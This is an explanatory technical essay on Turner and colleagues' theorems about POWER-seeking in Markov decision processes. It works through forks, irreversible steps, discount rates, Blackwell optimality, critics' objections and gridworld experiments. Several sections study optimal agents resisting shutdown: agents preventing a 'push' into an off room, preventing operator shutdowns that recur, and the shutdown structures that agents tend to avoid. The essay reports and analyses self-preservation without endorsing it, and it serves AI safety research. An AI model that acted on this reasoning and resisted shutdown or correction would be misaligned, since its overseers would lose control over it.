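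Small losses of the first kind can still make some states better than others. Turner and colleagues describe an agent in a communicating MDP that receives a new task at regular intervals, with enough time between tasks to reach any state. The agent does best to use that time to move to the state with the highest average optimal value and start the next task there. The advantage of a good position depends on the discount rate. If two states lead to each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ)/γ. This bound is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, whereas in version two the POWER of O is 0.3 below that of the other rooms at every discount rate.

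## When an irreversible step favours one action over another

The lasting gap in POWER in version two comes from a step the agent can't undo. Only such a step can lower the best average reward the agent can achieve, because an agent with a guaranteed way back could return and then do as well as before.

An irreversible step does not always favour one action over another. Some irreversible steps leave the agent no worse off in the long run, and others leave it equally worse off whichever action it takes. Whether a step favours one action depends on which long-run outcomes remain after each, and Turner and colleagues prove two results for comparing them.

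### Comparing sets of outcomes

Both results use the idea that one set of RSDs "contains a copy" of another. A set D contains a copy of D′ if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs, leaving the rest alone, turns every RSD in D′ into an RSD in D. For example, {stay in B, stay in C} contains a copy of {stay in O}, because swapping O and B turns "stay in O" into "stay in B".

The results also exclude dominated RSDs, which are never the only best choice. An RSD is non-dominated if some reward function gives it a strictly higher average reward than every other available RSD. Alternating between two rooms is dominated when the agent can stay in either of them.

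Proposition 6.12 compares two states, s and s′, at γ = 1. If the recurrent state distributions (RSDs) available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward function distributions, where "most" is defined by counting permutations. If s also has a non-dominated RSD outside that copy, the reverse statement is false, so the count is not always a tie.

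Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are both available from the same state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- The RSDs in D and D′ share no states with any non-dominated RSD outside both sets.

Then, for most distributions of reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse is again false. The theorem also covers a single known reward function, because that is a distribution with all its weight on one point.

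The proof swaps rewards according to the relabelling, much as the proof of Corollary 6.14 swaps the rewards of two 1-cycles. The second condition ensures the swap leaves the value of every other relevant outcome unchanged.

A small example shows what goes wrong without that condition. An agent can enter y, a terminal state, or x. In x it can stay, or it can step to z, from which it must then return to x. Let D contain only "stay in x" and D′ only "stay in y". Swapping x and y turns each set into the other, yet with independent uniform rewards, staying in y is optimal in 5/12 of draws and staying in x in only 4/12. In the remaining 3/12, the optimal choice is to alternate between x and z. This alternation shares the state x with D and beats staying there whenever z has the higher reward. If D also includes the alternation, the second condition holds, and D contains the optimal choice in 7/12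 of draws, compared with 5/12 for D′.

### The fork

Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up. To apply it to the choice of action, Turner and colleagues consider a state where two actions lead to sets of RSDs with no member in common, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends to be average-optimal, by Theorem 6.13, and tends to lead to more POWER, by Proposition 6.12. They remark that such states seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

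The two sets can have "no member in common" only if neither action can be undone. If the agent could undo one action, it could go back and take the other, so the second action's outcomes would belong to both sets. Each set must therefore include every outcome still available after the agent has taken the action once. In version one of the four rooms, staying in A for one step rules out nothing, so "stay" and "go to B" do not form a fork.

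At a simple fork, an agent can go left to L, a terminal room, or right to a landing, where it can't stay, with doors to three terminal rooms, R1, R2 and R3. Swapping L and R1 shows that the set of rooms where the agent can end up after going right contains a copy of the set for going left. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER at γ = 1 is 1/2 for L and 3/4 for the landing. Going left is average-optimal in 1/4 of reward draws, and going right in 3/4.

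The agent never returns to the junction, so the count is the same whether we assume it takes an action there once or every time it is there. In version one of the four rooms, these two counts differed.

The theorem guarantees only that at least as many permutations of a reward function favour right as favour left. In this fork, the ratio is at least three to one for any reward function that favours left under some permutation, because each arrangement that makes L the best room has three counterparts, one for each room on the right. Turner and colleagues ask whether more suitable relabellings guarantee a stronger tendency in general, but leave the question open.

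### Irreversible steps that favour neither action

Suppose that, in version one of the four rooms, an agent at a junction can go straight to room A or take a one-way corridor that leads to A in ten more steps. Both actions are irreversible, because the agent can't return to the junction after either. But both lead to the same four rooms, and the corridor contains no recurrent class, so the optimal average reward is the same after either action.

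The corridor does matter to an agent that discounts. An earlier version of the paper gives the POWER of a state that lies ℓ forced steps before a state t:

POWER = (1 − γ^ℓ) × E[reward of one state] + γ^ℓ × POWER(t, γ)

With uniform rewards, the ten-step corridor has POWER of about 0.60 at γ = 0.9, 0.77 at γ = 0.99 and 0.797 at γ = 0.999. Room A has POWER 0.8 at each of these values. The difference comes from the delay in the corridor and disappears as γ approaches 1.

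In a tree with constant branching, by contrast, every step reduces the agent's options. If each state offers two irreversible moves and the tree ends after three moves in eight terminal states, the first move rules out four of the eight. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 falls from 8/9 at the root to 4/5, then 2/3, then 1/2, whichever moves the agent makes. Each branch contains a copy of the other, so Theorem 6.13 applies in both directions and the count is an exact tie for every reward function, though a particular agent may still strongly prefer one branch. The tendency to favour one move comes from a difference in how many terminal states each move rules out. If the left branch had one fewer terminal state, going right would rule out three states and going left would rule out four, so right would be favoured by 4/7 to 3/7.

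Sometimes the losses differ but neither set of RSDs contains a copy of the other. Suppose one action leads to a terminal room, x, and the other leads to two rooms, y and z, between which the agent must alternate forever. The first RSD puts all its weight on x, while the second puts half on y and half on z, so no relabelling of states can turn one into the other.

The comparison is between R(x) and the average of R(y) and R(z). With uniform rewards, each is the larger with probability 1/2. Now suppose that high rewards are more common, so that the probability of a reward below r is r² for r between 0 and 1. A single reward then has mean 2/3 and mean square 1/2, and the probability that x wins is

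1 − E[((R(y) + R(z))/2)²] = 1 − (1/2 + 1/2 + 2 × 4/9)/4 = 19/36

If the reward distribution is mirrored so that low rewards are more common, x wins with probability 17/36. POWER doesn't distinguish the two branches, since in each case both have POWER equal to the mean reward.

Counting permutations doesn't show which action is favoured either. If one of the three rooms has reward 1 and the others 0, the pair is better in two arrangements and x in one. If one room has reward 0 and the others 1, x is better in two and the pair in one. Because these majorities are opposite, neither action is favoured for "most" reward functions. An earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues proves that, even with independent rewards, the graph alone does not always determine which action is more often optimal.

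Randomness can break the copy in the same way. A fair coin toss between two terminal rooms also gives an RSD with half its weight on each, so it produces the same figures as the forced alternation. On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, a commenter called Ofer applied this to the paper's Pac-Man example. If a ghost moves at random and the final screen shows where it was, a player who survives the next move can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, whereas dying at once leads to one screen for certain. The set of outcomes after surviving then contains no copy of the outcome after dying, so the theorem doesn't apply. The proof no longer shows that optimal players tend to keep Pac-Man alive, though that may still be true. Turner and colleagues list irregular randomness as an obstacle and hope for later results about sets that are "almost similar".

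### More POWER, less often optimal

The paper gives an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal less often. The following layout reproduces its figures. From a junction, the agent can go to X or to a landing. In X it can stay forever or go on to the landing. From the landing it must go to one of two terminal rooms, T1 or T2. The agent can never go back.

After going to X, the agent can still settle in X, T1 or T2, so the POWER of X at γ = 1 is 3/4. After going to the landing, it can no longer settle in X, only in T1 or T2, so the POWER of the landing is 2/3.

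But when T1 is the best room, going to X first delays the agent's arrival at T1 by a step and, if γ is close to 1, lowers its total discounted reward by about R(T1) − R(X). The agent therefore goes straight to the landing in the 2/3 of draws where T1 or T2 is the best room, and to X in the other 1/3. This layout is not a fork, because the outcomes available after the landing are also available after X.

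At γ = 1, the delay doesn't reduce average reward, so going to X is average-optimal in every draw, while going to the landing is average-optimal in 2/3 of draws. A tendency among average-optimal policies can therefore reverse at discount rates just below 1. This can't happen in a true fork with independent continuous rewards, because the two actions lead to different outcomes, which almost never have exactly the same average reward.

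POWER also differs from the frequency of optimal actions because it averages the size of the gains, while the frequency counts only how often an action is best, however small the margin. Here, in the draws where X is best, the agent gains something forever. An agent that had to move before learning its reward function would do well to go to X, but one that already knows its reward function usually has no reason to.

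Ofer described an environment where this happens at almost every step, a one-way street. The agent can stay at its current position or move to the next one, and the final position represents shutdown. With five positions and independent uniform rewards, the figures are:

| Position | POWER at γ = 1 | Share of draws in which moving on is optimal, for γ just below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
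| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | no move available |

Each move gives up a position for good and lowers POWER, yet most optimal agents move from each of the first three positions. Turner replied that an agent starting at position 1 still tends to stop before the last position, as it does here in 4/5 of draws. He also explained that the street does not meet the condition for a fork, because an agent that stays for one step can still reach every outcome that moving would have left available.

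### Recording every action

Ofer's more far-reaching objection used the tree with constant branching. One can add a record of all the agent's past actions to the state of any environment. The record affects nothing else, but different histories now always lead to different states, so no state recurs. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the graph becomes a tree with constant branching, in which no action has an advantage.

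In the four rooms, let the record cover three moves, after which the final state lasts forever. There are 4³ = 64 final states, and each first move leaves 16 of them reachable. This holds for going to O even when O has no exit, because the agent still has four actions there, and each adds a different entry to the record while keeping the agent in O. The versions with and without an exit from O therefore have the same tree of states. If the 64 final states have independent rewards, going to O is optimal in 1/4 of draws, the same as any other first move.

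Ofer found this result unacceptable for a theory of power-seeking. In his view, the idea that agents with many different goals would acquire resources and avoid interference should still apply when someone attaches a log to the world. He added that no actual log is needed if every past action can in principle be worked out from the full state, which he thought plausible for detailed models of the real world. He started from the example of a sales chatbot whose state is the whole text of a conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window.

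Turner accepted the construction and agreed that, for most reward functions on the enlarged set of states, no kind of action has a general advantage. But he argued that this result answers a different question. A reward function that can depend on the log can reward any sequence of actions, including pointless ones, so it is easy to write goals that give the agent no reason to survive. Goals that depend only on the original state still tend to favour the same actions in the larger model, but their rewards no longer look like independent draws. He also objected that the log is unlike an ordinary part of the world because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed.

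More generally, Turner held that tendencies depend on the structure of the model, not on how complicated the world is. In his view, the way a particular agent represents states and actions, together with how its environment behaves, determines that structure. Ofer replied that most reward functions that depend on the history are complicated, and that a log is a tiny part of the world, so its presence should not change what most reasonable goals recommend.

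The four-room example shows what is right in both positions. Suppose the states keep the record, but the reward of a final state depends only on the room. In version two, all 16 final states after a first move to O then have the same reward, R(O), and that move is average-optimal in 1/4 of draws, while going to B is average-optimal in all of them. In version one, both moves are average-optimal in every draw. The missing exit therefore matters again, although every step in both models is irreversible. Turner is right that the mathematics gives consistent answers once the states and rewards are fixed. But if states are described in so much detail that none ever recurs, everything is irreversible, including a shutdown followed by a restart. Saying that an agent can undo a step requires specifying which differences between states its goals ignore.

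### The result for every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 avoids the restriction to γ = 1 by asking for a much closer resemblance. It compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s, and looks at visit distributions in place of RSDs, so the timing of every visit has to match as well. Suppose the visit distributions available to policies that take a in s contain a copy of those available to policies that take a′. The proposition then makes two claims, each with a further condition:

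- If the agent can't reach s again after taking a′, then for most bounded distributions of reward functions, a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these two actions in s, then for most distributions, a is optimal at least as often as a′.

Both claims hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If a also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claims are false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

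In Turner and colleagues' example, going left leads to two connected rooms, and the agent can stay in only one of them. Going right leads just as quickly to a similar pair, but the agent can stay in either room. Anything the agent can do on the left, it can also do on the right at the same times, so going right tends to be optimal for both short-sighted and farsighted agents. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 2/3 on the right, compared with the 7/12 given earlier for a pair like the one on the left.

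The fork with L on the left and three rooms on the right fails this test, because the agent can reach L one step sooner than R1, R2 or R3. If rewards are uniform, including the landing's, going left is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/4. As the agent becomes more farsighted, the probability that going right is optimal therefore rises from 1/2 towards 3/4. Adding an empty room on the way to L would equalise the timing, and Proposition 6.9 would then apply.

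The POWER claim requires that the agent can't return to s after taking a′, the action that loses options. The proof relies on this condition because the proposition compares policies that always take a′ in s, but the POWER of the state after a′ takes in everything the agent can do from there. If the agent could go back to s and take a, the comparison would leave out some of those options. When it can't return, its choice in s no longer matters after the first step, so the policies that always take a′ in s cover everything the agent can do after a′.

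The claim about optimality does not always require that the agent be unable to return to s. If a and a′ are the only actions in s, the claim can hold even when the agent can return, but it then concerns the action a stationary policy takes on every visit to s, not a single step. If a third action in s leads somewhere else, the claim's condition rules out a return too, because the agent could come back and use the third action to reach states that would then count as reachable after a or a′.

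The POWER condition allows the agent to return after a, the action that keeps its options. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. The proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later, while one that has broken it can't restore it. The condition would fail if the robot could mend the vase and return to where it was, even if mending succeeded only once in a million attempts, because a state counts as reachable whenever the probability of getting there is above zero.

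## Slow or unlikely return, and agents with finite horizons

If mending a broken vase works once in a million attempts, the definitions count the break as reversible. An agent with γ a little below 1 has little reason to treat the break as reversible, because it can expect to spend about a million steps mending the vase to get its old options back. The theory guarantees equal POWER across a communicating MDP only at γ = 1. At lower γ, how much an agent loses by entering a state depends on how long it takes to get out again, so the difference between reversible and irreversible steps becomes a matter of degree.

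### A lock that opens after k steps

Suppose that in version one of the four rooms, O has a lock. Once the agent is inside, the door stays shut for k steps and then opens for good. With independent uniform rewards, a free agent would spend those steps in the best room, which pays 4/5 on average, while the agent in O gets 1/2 on average. It loses 0.3 per step until the door opens. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ puts it on the scale of a single step's reward:

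normalised loss = (1−γ) × 0.3 × (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = 0.3(1 − γ^k)

A lock that never opens costs the full 0.3, which is the gap in POWER between O and the other rooms in version two.

| Steps in O | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The loss from a temporary lock depends on the return time relative to the agent's horizon, 1/(1−γ). The horizon is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. It is also the expected lifetime of an agent that doesn't discount but has a probability of 1−γ of ceasing to exist after each step. A lock that lasts one horizon causes about 63% of the loss that a permanent lock does, and a lock that lasts a hundredth of a horizon causes about 1%. At γ = 0.999, a lock of 10,000 steps is therefore as bad as a permanent one, to two decimal places. At γ =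 0.9999, the same lock lasts only one horizon, so it is as bad as a lock of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

A fixed deadline has a similar effect. An agent with exactly N steps left and no discounting loses an average of 0.3 × k/N per step if the lock opens before the deadline, and 0.3 per step if it doesn't.

A discount rate also means little without the length of a step. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.99 per day and loses one day to a locked door. With hourly steps, the same preferences require a discount rate of about 0.9996, and the delay lasts 24 steps. The normalised loss is 0.003 either way. Calling an agent "farsighted" because its γ is close to 1 is therefore uninformative unless we know how long the relevant delays are in the same units.

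### A door that might open

Now let the door open with probability p at each step. The probability that the agent is still in O after t steps is (1−p)^t, so the normalised loss is

0.3 × (1−γ) / (1 − γ(1−p))

If T = 1/p is the expected return time and H = 1/(1−γ) is the horizon, the loss becomes 0.3 × T/(T + H − 1). When T and H are both 1,000 steps, the loss is 0.15, compared with 0.19 for a lock of exactly 1,000 steps. It is smaller because the agent avoids much of the loss when it gets out early, while discounting limits the extra loss from a very long stay.

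| Chance of return per step | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.999999 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The order of the two limits matters. For any fixed positive p, the loss vanishes as γ goes to 1. This limit describes an infinitely patient agent in a world where the door will eventually open. If γ is instead fixed below 1, the loss approaches 0.3 as p goes to 0. Here the agent has a fixed horizon, and the door will almost certainly stay shut throughout it.

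The POWER of O falls short of the other rooms' by (1−p) times this loss, because POWER leaves out the agent's current step in O. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is a continuous function of γ all the way up to γ = 1, so in any one environment the gap closes without a jump, though it can close very steeply. Close to γ = 1, the gap is about 0.3(1−γ)/p. If p is one in a million, γ has to be well above 0.999999 before most of the gap disappears.

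In the example of the push into O, the rewards are again 0.2 in A, 0.9 in B, 0.4 in C and 0.6 in O, and the agent in B can prevent the push by spending 100 steps in C. At γ = 0.999, prevention reduces total discounted reward by about 48. The push reduces it by 300 if O has no exit and by 299.7 if the door opens with a chance of one in a million per step. The agent should therefore prevent the push in both cases, although only the environment without an exit satisfies the premise about terminal states. Prevention stops being worthwhile when the expected return time falls below about 188 steps. This threshold is far below the agent's horizon because the choice also depends on how much reward the agent loses by preventing the push.

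Any chance of return, however small, therefore removes the theorem's premise, yet a small enough chance does not change what an agent with a fixed horizon should do. A proof that an environment is communicating rules out lasting differences in average reward, but an agent with γ = 0.999 may still have almost as much reason to stay out of O as it would if O were terminal.

### Policies that still count bounded losses

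As γ approaches 1, the normalised loss goes to zero for every positive p, but the total loss does not. In the push example, an agent that expects to spend 1/p steps in O loses about 0.3/p. Whether this total loss matters to a perfectly farsighted agent depends on the definition of perfect farsightedness.

With a fixed chance of return, preventing one push and accepting it are both average-optimal, but a Blackwell-optimal agent, whose policy stays optimal at every γ close enough to 1, has a definite preference. As γ approaches 1, the reward lost by preventing the push approaches 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the reward lost by accepting it approaches 0.3/p, so the agent prevents the push if the expected return time exceeds about 167 steps. Resisting a temporary outage can therefore be Blackwell-optimal in a communicating MDP.

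The possibility of return limits how much resistance is worthwhile. If the expected return time is 1,000 steps, a Blackwell-optimal agent will spend at most 600 steps in C to prevent the push. If O had no exit, there would be no such maximum.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) presents the argument. The value of a stationary policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Because a finite MDP has finitely many states and stationary policies, none of these differences changes sign once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal at one such γ is therefore optimal at every larger γ below 1.

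Grand-Clément and Petrik add that every finite MDP has what they call a Blackwell discount factor, a value of γ above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They derive an upper bound on it when the rewards and probabilities are rational, but the bound depends on the MDP. In the push example, an expected return time of 170 steps makes the push cost 51 in the limit, just above the 50 for prevention. An agent then prefers prevention only if γ exceeds about 0.99983, so even a horizon of 5,000 steps is too short for it to act like a Blackwell-optimal agent. As the expected return time falls toward about 167 steps, this threshold approaches 1, so no single value of γ is close enough to 1 for all environments.

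The two criteria can differ even when the agent has no choice between separate long-run outcomes. As *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes, an average-optimal policy can fail to be Blackwell-optimal even in a unichain MDP. Suppose an agent in A can go directly to B, where it must stay forever, or spend one step in C on the way. Both routes have the same average reward, but if B gives a higher reward than C, only the direct route is Blackwell-optimal.

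The m-discount criteria range from average optimality to Blackwell optimality. A policy is m-discount optimal if its shortfall from the best possible total discounted reward, divided by (1−γ)^m, goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For m = −1, this is average optimality. The shortfall is multiplied by 1−γ, so any policy with a bounded shortfall meets the criterion. For m = 0, the shortfall itself must go to zero, so accepting the push fails whenever preventing it would yield a fixed amount more total discounted reward. For m = ∞, the criterion is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

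An agent that tolerates small errors is closer to the average-optimal one. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves, for a class of models that also allows uncertainty about the transition probabilities, that an average-optimal policy comes within any chosen margin ε of the best normalised return once γ is close enough to 1. At a fixed γ of 0.999, an agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε = 0.01 can still accept a substantial outage, a lock of up to 33 steps in the four-room example with uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the December 2020 version of their paper that their results are poorly suited to policies that are only approximately optimal.

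Shutdowns that each cause a bounded loss can still lower the long-run average reward if they recur forever. Suppose operators push the agent from B into O for 1,000 steps once every 10,000 steps, and the agent can prevent each push by spending 100 steps in C. Accepting every push lowers its average reward by 0.03 per step, while preventing every push lowers it by 0.005. Preventing every push is therefore better than accepting every push, even for an agent that cares only about average reward. The earlier conclusion that a restart leaves the long-run average unchanged applies to any finite number of shutdowns, but not to a policy of accepting shutdown at regular intervals forever.

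### POWER from short travel times

When γ is below 1, some states in a communicating MDP can have more POWER than others because travel takes time, even though the agent can return to any state it leaves. The difference is easy to calculate for the three-position corridor, where the agent can stay or move to an adjacent position, if the rewards are again independent and uniform.

From the middle, the agent can be in any of the three positions on the next step, so the POWER of the middle is 3/4 at every discount rate. An agent on the left needs two steps to reach the right and has to collect the middle's reward on the way. Its POWER is

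(16 + γ + γ²)/24

which rises from 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent to 3/4 for a perfectly farsighted one. The advantage of the middle is (1−γ)(2+γ)/24. This is about 0.05 at γ = 0.5, 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

The middle keeps an advantage in total discounted reward, however. Its average optimal value exceeds that of the left by γ(2+γ)/24, which approaches 1/8 as γ approaches 1. The difference in POWER therefore vanishes in that limit, but a Blackwell-optimal agent that has to choose a starting position before it learns its rewards still prefers the middle.

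This is the situation in Turner and colleagues' example of an agent that receives periodic tasks with downtime between them. If each task draws new rewards, waiting in the middle earns about 1/8 more per task than waiting on the left, provided that tasks are long and γ is very close to 1. If a task arrives every 100 steps, the advantage averages about 0.00125 per step over the agent's life. The agent has a reason to seek a good position even though it can always correct a bad one, but the travel time it saves limits the benefit.

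### Maps of POWER in mazes

POWER is impractical to calculate by hand in larger environments. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, worked with Simon Suo on software that computes it in gridworlds, which are environments made of square cells. The agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent open cell. Harris drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, computed optimal policies for the sampled reward functions, and coloured each cell according to its POWER. Gladstone AI later released the code as POWERplay, with sample results for anyone who wants to repeat the experiments.

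In the 3-by-3 grid on the first map, the centre has more POWER than the corners. An agent in a corner may need four steps to reach the best cell, while one in the centre needs at most two. The limits at both ends of the discount range follow from the expected maximum of n uniform draws, which is n/(n+1). As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts, so POWER approaches 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at the middle of an edge and 5/6 in the centre. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 9/10 everywhere, because the agent can settle in any of the nine cells.

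Harris then used a 7-by-7 maze and compared discount rates from 0.01 to 0.99. At γ = 0.01, POWER depends almost entirely on the number of cells the agent can occupy on the next step. It is lowest in dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions, and roughly the same at all junctions wherever they are in the maze. The one-step formula gives about 2/3 for dead ends, 3/4 for corridors and 4/5 for junctions of three passages.

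At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the other it can reach any cell in at most 7. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both junctions, but the farsighted agent has more at the more central one. A larger, irregular grid of 220 cells shows the same change from local to global effects.

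Harris concludes that POWER becomes concentrated in fewer states as the planning horizon grows. The maps support this as a description of which cells rank highest, but they don't show how large the differences are. In the animation that runs through the discount rates, the colours are scaled to the highest and lowest values within each frame, so small differences can look as large as big ones. From the more central junction, the agent needs at most six of the steps that POWER counts to reach the best cell. The junction's POWER is therefore at least 0.99⁶, or about 94%, of the greatest possible value in that maze at γ = 0.99, and at least 99.4% at γ = 0.999. Since the agent can get from every open cell to every other, the differences between cells must disappear as γ approaches 1.

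Harris suggests that this concentration might lead several farsighted agents to compete for a few central cells, though he says single-agent experiments can't establish this. He also says that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon. That is true in his grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in the earlier example of a state next to one that the agent must leave at once.

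A commenter on Harris's post asked whether a person's power, if it means having options, can only decline over a finite life, so that babies have more of it than adults. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed an experiment in which the agent enters an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns. The four rooms give a simple version. Let the agent move freely among them for n more steps and then enter a fifth room, D, forever, with another independent uniform reward. Its POWER is

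0.8 − 0.3γⁿ

At γ = 0.999, POWER is 0.80 with 10,000 steps left, 0.69 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 10. It declines with age, as the commenter expected, and most of the decline comes within a few horizons of the end. But at γ = 1, POWER is 1/2 at every age, because every policy ends in D and the average reward depends only on the reward there.

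## Shutdown, destruction and commitment as irreversible events

If permanent shutdown is inevitable, a perfectly farsighted agent has nothing to decide. The theorems apply to shutdown only when the agent can influence whether it happens, and what they then imply depends on what is still possible afterwards. "Shutdown" can mean switching a machine off for the night, retraining it before switching it back on, or scrapping it, and each of these has a different structure in an MDP.

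### What each event rules out

The table covers these events, along with damage to the environment and binding commitments. A loss is one-sided if the alternative action rules out less.

| Event | Structure | Long-run outcomes lost | One-sided? | Implication at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, no restart | Terminal state | All except staying off | Yes | Agents tend to avoid it |
| Shutdown, certain restart | State with an exit | None | No loss | No reason to avoid a single shutdown |
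| Shutdown, one uncertain chance of restart | Chance step, back or into a terminal state | All except staying off, if the restart fails | Yes | Agents tend to avoid it |
| Destruction of the agent | Closed set of states where actions have no effect | All that the agent could have brought about | Yes | Agents tend to avoid it if survival offers similar outcomes |
| Breaking a vase | One-way step between two similar sets of states | All with the vase intact | Yes | Agents tend not to break it at once |
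| Binding commitment | One-way step into a smaller or different set | Whatever the commitment excludes | Depends on what refusing excludes | Agents tend to choose the side with more outcomes, if the sets are similar |

The classification doesn't depend on whether the agent or other people control the restart from O. An MDP doesn't represent operators separately, so their behavior is part of the transition function, like the doors. If they are certain to restart the agent, or have a fixed chance of doing so each day, the process is communicating even though the agent can do nothing while it is off.

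Suppose instead that the operators decide only once, on the day of the shutdown, whether to restart the agent. They restart it in room A with probability q and otherwise leave it off forever. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of the agent's position just after shutdown is 0.8q + 0.5(1−q) at γ = 1, which is 0.3(1−q) below the POWER of the other rooms. For q = 0.9 the gap is 0.03. The gap would close as the agent became more farsighted if the chance of a restart recurred at every step, but it doesn't close when there is only one decision. For any q below 1, the shutdown lowers the best expected long-run average reward in 3/4 of reward draws.

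Destruction resembles shutdown without a restart, except that the world may keep changing. If day and night still alternate after the agent is destroyed, the long-run outcome puts half its weight on each. This outcome is not a 1-cycle, so Corollary 6.14 does not cover it. Theorem 6.13 can still apply if a surviving agent has outcomes of the same shape, such as staying in a room through day and night.

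In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney gives a shorter argument that doesn't need permutations. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same result by choosing to do nothing, so survival keeps that outcome available and usually adds others. For this to hold, the agent's goal must not depend on whether the agent exists, because a world with an idle robot differs from a world without the robot.

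To model Turner and colleagues' vase example, suppose a robot can move freely among three positions and break the vase from any of them. This gives three states with the vase intact and three with it broken, and the rewards are again independent and uniform. At γ = 1, POWER is 6/7 before the break and 3/4 after it. The best of the six states has an intact vase in half of the draws, and in those draws breaking the vase lowers the long-run average reward. In the other half, the robot will eventually break the vase anyway, which is why Turner and colleagues limit their claim to breaking it *immediately*.

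The figure stays at one half however many positions the room has, unlike the share for a single terminal off state, which shrinks as positions are added. If the goal depends only on where the robot stands, breaking the vase does not reduce the reward it can get in the long run.

A commitment that only removes options, such as the agent locking itself in room A, can lower its best long-run average but never raise it. People usually commit themselves because others respond, and a modeller has to write those responses into the transitions. Suppose a partner offers the agent five new rooms if it gives up its four old ones forever. If the offer lapses today, the agent must choose permanently between the two sets of rooms, and signing is average-optimal in 5/9 of draws. If the offer stays open, waiting another day rules out nothing, while signing now lowers the long-run average in 4/9 of draws.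 Whether the theorems favour the commitment depends on the deadline as well as the contract. They favour neither of two contracts that offer equally many rooms and have the same deadline.

### Pac-Man after "game over"

Turner and colleagues model the end of a Pac-Man game as a terminal state that shows the final configuration. Many moves within a game are irreversible because eaten pellets don't come back. If a button started a new game and reward were counted across games, the player could finish or lose the current game, start again and play towards any position that is possible in the game. The whole process would then be communicating, provided the player could always bring a game to an end.

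The button also removes the difficulty with ghosts that move at random, because the player can start new games until the desired final screen appears, then stay there. Each final screen becomes a long-run outcome that the player can guarantee. The corollary about 1-cycles therefore applies, but it no longer gives the player a reason to avoid dying.

A particular score function can still give the player a reason to stay alive. Suppose the player earns one point per step while alive, and a new game takes ten steps to load. Dying after every 100 steps of play gives an average of 0.91 points per step, and dying after every 1,000 gives 0.99. Surviving longer raises the average because the player dies repeatedly and loses ten steps each time, although no death rules out any long-run outcome.

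*MDPs are not subjective*, an essay on Turner's website, responds to the objection that his results depend on the modeller's choices, a view he once shared. A critic might suggest that the game-over screen is really five googolplex different terminal states, which would make optimal policies tend to die immediately. Turner answers that this suggestion is a claim about how the agent encodes its observations, and that it is "both falsifiable and false".

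This is a good answer to how many states there are, once someone has built the agent. The designers can still decide whether the task includes a restart button and whether rewards from the next game count. Turner also leaves out hardware failures and gamma rays, which he thinks are not worth modelling over the length of training. That is reasonable for most discount rates below 1, but at γ = 1 even such a rare event can determine whether the process is communicating.

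Most training in simulated environments runs in episodes. The agent begins in a starting state and acts until it reaches a terminal state or a time limit. The learning algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that episode, and the environment resets. This total excludes rewards from later episodes, so every terminal state is final under the objective, even though the simulator may return to the start thousands of times.

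Ending an episode is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the agent can end the episode or settle in one of three rooms whose rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If ending is worth 0, a farsighted agent prefers to end the episode when all three rooms have negative rewards, which happens in 1/8 of draws. If the reward for ending is also a random draw, as in Turner and colleagues' model, ending is best in 1/4 of draws. If a task subtracts one point for every step, the agent should end the episode as soon as it can.

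When a time limit interrupts an episode only for convenience, many algorithms add the estimated value of the last state to the final reward instead of adding 0, so the agent learns as if the episode had continued. Whether an interruption counts as irreversible then depends on which of these values the algorithm uses.

### A trained agent in a new situation

Turner and colleagues count reward functions without considering how an agent comes to have one. Krakovna and Kramar examine whether agents would still tend to avoid shutdown after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward function drawn at random from all those for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They call these functions the training-compatible goals.

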